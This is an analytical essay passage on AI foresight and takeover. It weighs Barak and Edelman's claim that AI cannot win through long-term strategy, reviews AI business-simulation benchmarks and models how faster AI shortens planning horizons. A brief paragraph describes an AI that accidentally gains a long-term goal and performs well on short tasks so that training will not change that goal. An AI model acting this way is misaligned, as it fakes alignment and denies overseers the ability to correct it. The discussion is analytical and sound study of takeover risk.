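To beat an opponent, a planner only has to see slightly further ahead than the opponent. In June 1944 Allied meteorologists predicted a short break in the bad weather over the English Channel. The Normandy landings surprised German commanders, who had expected the weather to prevent an invasion. Small advantages also add up over many contests. Someone who wins 51 per cent of even bets has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets. The advantage is barely noticeable after one bet, though, and a company or country may make too few big strategic decisions for small advantages to add up.

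Another reader of the essay objected that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that people could not match, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists. This is a fair criticism of their title, which states without qualification that AI won't take over by playing "3-dimensional chess". It applies less to the essay itself, which claims only that such strategies are unlikely to give AI a large advantage.

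The argument about training has held up less well. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train language models on long tasks, as critics at the time predicted. Testing whether an engineer's code works tends to produce better software than judging whether each step looks sensible, so developers have a commercial reason to reward AI for results, including results that take longer and longer to appear.

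An AI might also acquire a long-term goal by chance during short-term training. It would then have a reason to do well on every short task, because poor results would lead the training to change its goal. Nobody knows how likely this is. Barak and Edelman accept that such goals could arise by accident, but they expect preventing them to be easier than giving an AI the right long-term goals.

The limits on foresight apply to both people and AI. If nobody can usefully plan ten years ahead, an AI seeking power doesn't need to. It could do what it was best at, such as breaking into computers or earning money, and replan as it went. People's long-term judgement would not protect them from an AI that was far better at these shorter tasks.

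Barak and Edelman answer that people would have their own AI to help with the same tasks. For example, it could help them write software with a mathematical proof that certain attacks cannot succeed. The outcome then depends on three things that can't be determined from chaos theory: whether people's tools are as capable as the AI they face, whether those tools reliably do what people want, and how much time is lost waiting for people to decide.

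Even in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, the human chief executive may not stay in charge. If neither people nor machines can be much good at long-term strategy, a company loses little by replacing its chief executive with a cheaper AI. A chief executive whose AI advisers were nearly always right might also end up approving whatever they recommended. But investors and customers may prefer a company run by a person they trust, which would give people an advantage unrelated to foresight.

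### AI agents in charge of businesses

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests how well a language model can run a simulated vending machine business, which involves ordering products from suppliers and keeping the machine stocked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well in its best run. In its shortest run, it failed to stock the machine, searched the web for emergency contacts and announced by email that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an urgent complaint. The run failed because the model did not recover from an ordinary problem, and foresight had little to do with it.

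Later simulations are harder. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a start-up for a simulated year, starting with $200,000 and facing a growing payroll and some clients who tried to cheat them. Only three models consistently ended with more money than they started with, though the best, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with an average of $1.27 million. One mistake behind the other models' failures was trying to do too many things at once.

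In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. In their own simulation, explicit rules determine almost everything. A model runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It must infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations, complaints and social media, while competitors improve their products and the economy changes.

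Counting each model's best run, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million, and a program that followed fixed rules beat all three. Opus 4.8 tried many things early and attracted many customers, but became passive once it had built up some cash and later lost every customer. Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept them, and was still adjusting its strategy late in the run.

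*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight different models compete, each running a company in the same market for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $500,000 and could revise its decisions once a week. In further runs, a program with fixed rules replaced each model in turn. The table shows each one's average gain or loss over 24 attempts.

| Company run by | Average gain or loss | Attempts ending in bankruptcy |
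|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0% |
| Fixed rules | −$47,000 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 37.5% |

The two best models seem to have done well by reacting to events. Astra repeatedly cut surplus stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more on marketing and expansion, then shrank the company when demand weakened. Both were replanning, which doesn't require forecasting the market a year ahead. Yan and colleagues offer these explanations only as hypotheses. They also found that, compared with the fixed rules, Sol left its competitors worse off on average and Astra left them better off.

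In *AutoVend* (2026), four out of five models also did worse than a simple stock-control rule at running a network of vending machines. These results give only limited support to Barak and Edelman's view that a simple rule does about as well as a sophisticated planner over long periods, because the people who write such rules can tune them to the simulation. Yan and colleagues chose theirs after a search through 75 simulated worlds, whereas the models had to learn about the market as they went.

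The models' results also differed by more than $500,000 in the same market, so ability clearly mattered a lot, though part of it was the ability to use the software reliably. A fairer test of Barak and Edelman's argument would include companies run by people with AI advisers, which none of these simulations has. In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents run all six businesses in a coffee supply chain of farms, roasters and shops. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most over 90 simulated days, closely followed by Astra.

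Real customers may be harder to deal with than simulated ones. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Staff talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, a loss it could have avoided by checking their cost before setting the price. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with newer models and better tools, including records of what each item had cost, and the shop did much better.

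## Planning horizons when the world speeds up

The simulated companies in these tests faced markets that changed at an ordinary pace. If AI speeds up research and business, competitors and technologies will change faster, and plans that once stayed useful for years may be out of date within months. This would shorten every planner's horizon, and it would hurt slow thinkers more than fast ones.

### Calendar time, events and thinking time

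We can measure a planning horizon in calendar time, in the number of events that will happen within it (elections, inventions, new competitors), or in the amount of thinking a planner can do within it. For people, these three measures have always been roughly proportional, so it has hardly mattered which one we used. Fast AI would change the proportions, so the choice would matter.

Suppose that every event adds some uncertainty, and that a forecast becomes useless after N events. If n events happen each year, the predictability horizon in years is

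T = N/n

If every process now runs s times as fast, sn events happen each year, and the horizon becomes

N/(sn) = T/s

When the world speeds up, forecasters can predict the same number of events ahead, but those events arrive sooner. The horizon formula for chaotic systems gives the same result, because errors in a system that runs s times as fast also grow s times as fast.

A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that many institutions plan about five years ahead, and gave political terms, degree courses and the development of new cars as examples. If the world changed ten times as fast, that horizon would shrink to six months, and a student starting a four-year degree would be preparing for a job market eight times that far away.

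A planner who thinks c times as fast as a person can do cT/s years' worth of human thinking before reaching the horizon. The table shows this for a person and two AI systems.

| Speed of the world | Horizon | Person's thinking time | AI thinking 10 times as fast | AI thinking 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 years | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 10 times normal | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
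| 100 times normal | 18 days | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |

The faster AI always has a hundred times as much thinking time as the person, but this advantage matters more in the lower rows. Suppose a good plan takes a year of thought. At normal speed, the person has plenty of time, and the AI may gain little from its extra centuries. In a world ten times as fast, both AI systems can still finish the plan, but the person can't. A company could divide the work among several people, but some reasoning has to happen in sequence. So a shorter horizon can increase a fast thinker's advantage, even though the AI can't see any further ahead in calendar time than anyone else.

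### Fast minds in slow surroundings

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a simulated society that runs on faster and faster computers. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up by the same factor, the inhabitants notice nothing. If they can look out at the real world, they see it slowing down, and the people in it seem slower but no less intelligent.

A mind that speeds up while its surroundings don't has more time to think about each observation, but it makes fewer observations per hour of thought. Hutter concludes that its decisions would be better reasoned but less informed, and he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. For an AI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person, a two-week laboratory test would take the equivalent of 38 years. Five years of its thought would therefore be worth less than five years of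 ordinary experience. The shortage of information would be less severe if the world sped up too. If both ran at ten times normal speed, the AI would see as many events per hour of thought as a person does today.

Speed would still matter if intelligence had an upper limit. Hutter points out that minds at that limit could differ only in their speed and in the information they had. He doubts that people are close to the limit, though he can't rule it out. If people were near it, he thinks they could record faster minds' actions and follow them in slow motion, at least until the recording equipment could no longer keep up. But they would understand the faster minds' plans too late to respond to them.

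### Hanson's economy of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes in detail what a very fast economy might be like. An "em", short for emulation, is a software copy of a particular human brain. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that an economy of ems would double roughly every month, whereas today's doubles about every 15 years. A typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a person, so it would experience most of a century between doublings and have to retire at about the end of that time.

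If events speed up as much as economic growth does, Hanson's world runs 180 times as fast as ours, and a five-year planning horizon shrinks to ten days. A typical em can do almost 28 years' worth of human thinking in those ten days. The world would also seem to change more slowly to the em than ours does to us, because our economy doubles every 15 years, while the em experiences more than 80 years between doublings. Ems could therefore have long careers and make what they would consider long-term plans, even though their economy would seem to change too fast for anyone living at human speed to plan for.

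Hanson bases the monthly doubling on earlier changes in growth. By his figures, which Hutter quotes, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. A similar jump from today's rate would make the economy double every three weeks to three months, but two jumps are very little evidence that there will be another.

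Economic growth may also be a poor measure of how quickly events happen. A reader commenting at Econlib (2016) joked that ems and AI systems could triple GDP every day by selling one another poetry. Another reader thought it quite possible for the economy to double every month, because an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection. But making the hardware and putting up the building don't get 1,000 times faster just because the planners think 1,000 times faster.

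Hanson expected ems to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, which looks much less likely now that language models have advanced so far. But the same arithmetic applies to any digital mind that runs as fast. Hanson doesn't claim to see far ahead in calendar time. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the age of ems might last only a year or two and that he didn't know what would come next. A typical em would experience that year or two as at least a thousand years.

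### Processes that keep their own pace

Many things would not speed up. Genewein and colleagues include "real time" among the fundamental limits on a superintelligence, because it has to wait for the results of any experiment it can't simulate accurately enough. They expect this to apply to the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. Building things also takes time.

Even when the world speeds up, forecasts of slow processes can look as many days or years ahead as before. Faster thinking by itself doesn't make the atmosphere change faster, so meteorologists can still forecast the weather ten days ahead. Everyone who will turn 18 in 2040 has already been born, so a school system can plan for them however fast software improves.

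Most plans depend on a mixture of fast and slow processes. Suppose half the events that could upset a plan become ten times as frequent and the other half don't change. Overall, such events become 5.5 times as frequent, which cuts a five-year planning horizon to about 11 months. The plan itself may not speed up nearly as much. If half of a five-year project is design work that AI does ten times as fast, and the other half is construction that takes as long as before, the project still takes two years and nine months. That is three times the new horizon, although the project used to finish just within the old one.

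How far ahead people can plan depends mainly on whatever changes fastest, but a project can't finish before its slowest steps do. Uneven acceleration therefore causes the most trouble for projects such as chip factories, which take years to build and serve a market that could change in months. Replanning helps only if the builders can still change the design. Slow steps also limit the acceleration. If new products need new factories, the market can't keep changing ten times as fast while factories take as long to build as they do now.

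### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the same idea to politics. They imagine the scientific and technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

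If people sped up as well, history would just take less time, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think people and their institutions are among the hardest things to accelerate. They compare the result to living through the last century at its normal speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the speed of human brains and institutional timetables would still limit how good the decisions were.

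"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not once AI can do as much research as people do. It estimates that the research labour AI can supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for human researchers. A century's progress in ten years would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. The paper raises this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but even in its cautious scenario effort grows ten-million-fold. These figures count better algorithms and more computing power as growth in AI labour, but leave out the help that better tools give human researchers. They also assume that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but even a vast amount of it might not.

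MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest fields don't set the average pace. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance enough to make up for slow progress in medicine. AI could also get more from old data and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the best experiments. This is a good answer for technology as a whole, but someone who needs a particular cancer drug still has to wait for its trials. Uneven progress is also enough to shorten planning horizons, since one fast-moving technology can make a plan fail.

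They want governments and companies to prepare now for a decade whose inventions nobody can foresee, for example by spreading data centres across several democratic countries and by removing rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI. These measures don't depend on predicting particular inventions, and governments would have much less time to agree on them once the acceleration had begun.

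### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked how much the world would speed up if a data centre ran millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejected both the idea that they would transform everything within days and the idea that they would add very little. He thinks extra intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force short of planes gains little from training more pilots. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better without a bigger accelerator.

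His other limits include the speed of cells and animals in experiments, laws, people's habits, and chaos. He thinks even a very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people can. He expects AI to keep improving itself quickly, but thinks these limits will increasingly constrain its effects.

Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around many of these limits, such as by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. His evidence is that important discoveries often come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If many such opportunities remain unnoticed, better thinking could speed up biology a great deal without faster experiments. He believes more talented researchers could make major discoveries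 of this kind at least ten times as often.

One difficulty with this argument is that missed opportunities are much easier to recognise afterwards, and we can't tell from the history of CRISPR how many remain. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, though he concedes a good deal to sceptics, including that a project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence could reduce. That would delay the cure without preventing it, and other technologies could meanwhile change the conditions the researchers had planned for.

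### Forecasts of AI progress

If planning horizons shrink where events move fastest, forecasts of AI should be among the first to become unreliable. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in April and May 2026, experts' median forecast for METR's task time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The figure reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, so the forecast allowed for only about 10 per cent more growth in nearly eight months. MacAskill and Moorhouse had reported in 2025 that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours in May to 6.7 by the end of December.

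Other forecasters seem to have expected too much progress. On Metaculus, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. This doesn't yet prove the earlier forecast wrong, because the event has not happened. The question also requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including learning an old Atari game, so the date can move later just because developers are working on other things.

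Forecasts that miss in both directions don't show that nobody can see far ahead in AI. We would expect such misses if nobody could, but good forecasters also make them over long horizons, because unbiased errors fall on both sides. The direction of the errors can show whether forecasters lean towards optimism or pessimism, but two examples are too few even for that. As with political forecasts, the errors may also come from poor forecasting, since the experts in the survey may just have been slow to notice how fast the measure was rising.

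Some of the uncertainty comes from the way growth compounds. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that AI algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year. The higher estimate gives twice as much progress as the lower one after one year, and 32 times as much after five. The gap grows exponentially, like an error in a chaotic system, but better measurements of the growth rate would narrow it, and AI companies already have much of the data. Genewein and colleagues add that the rate may change, for example if AI speeds up research or if ideas get harder to find, and that would be much harder to foresee.

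The overall trend may be more predictable than the details. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he might not have predicted what happened with coding. This is his own recollection of what he expected. In his 2024 essay he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and almost any outcome would fit that forecast.

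Experts are also unsure whether the great acceleration will happen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of AI researchers on the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41 to 60 per cent, and that answer has not changed since 2016. Planners therefore can't foresee the value of s either.

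A more direct test would compare today's six-month forecasts with similar six-month forecasts from ten years ago. If AI is moving faster and uncertainty grows with each event, today's forecasts about AI should beat a simple trend line by less than the older ones did, while forecasts about slower subjects, such as population, should be as good as before. The forecasters would need to be equally skilled, since better methods could hide a shrinking horizon.
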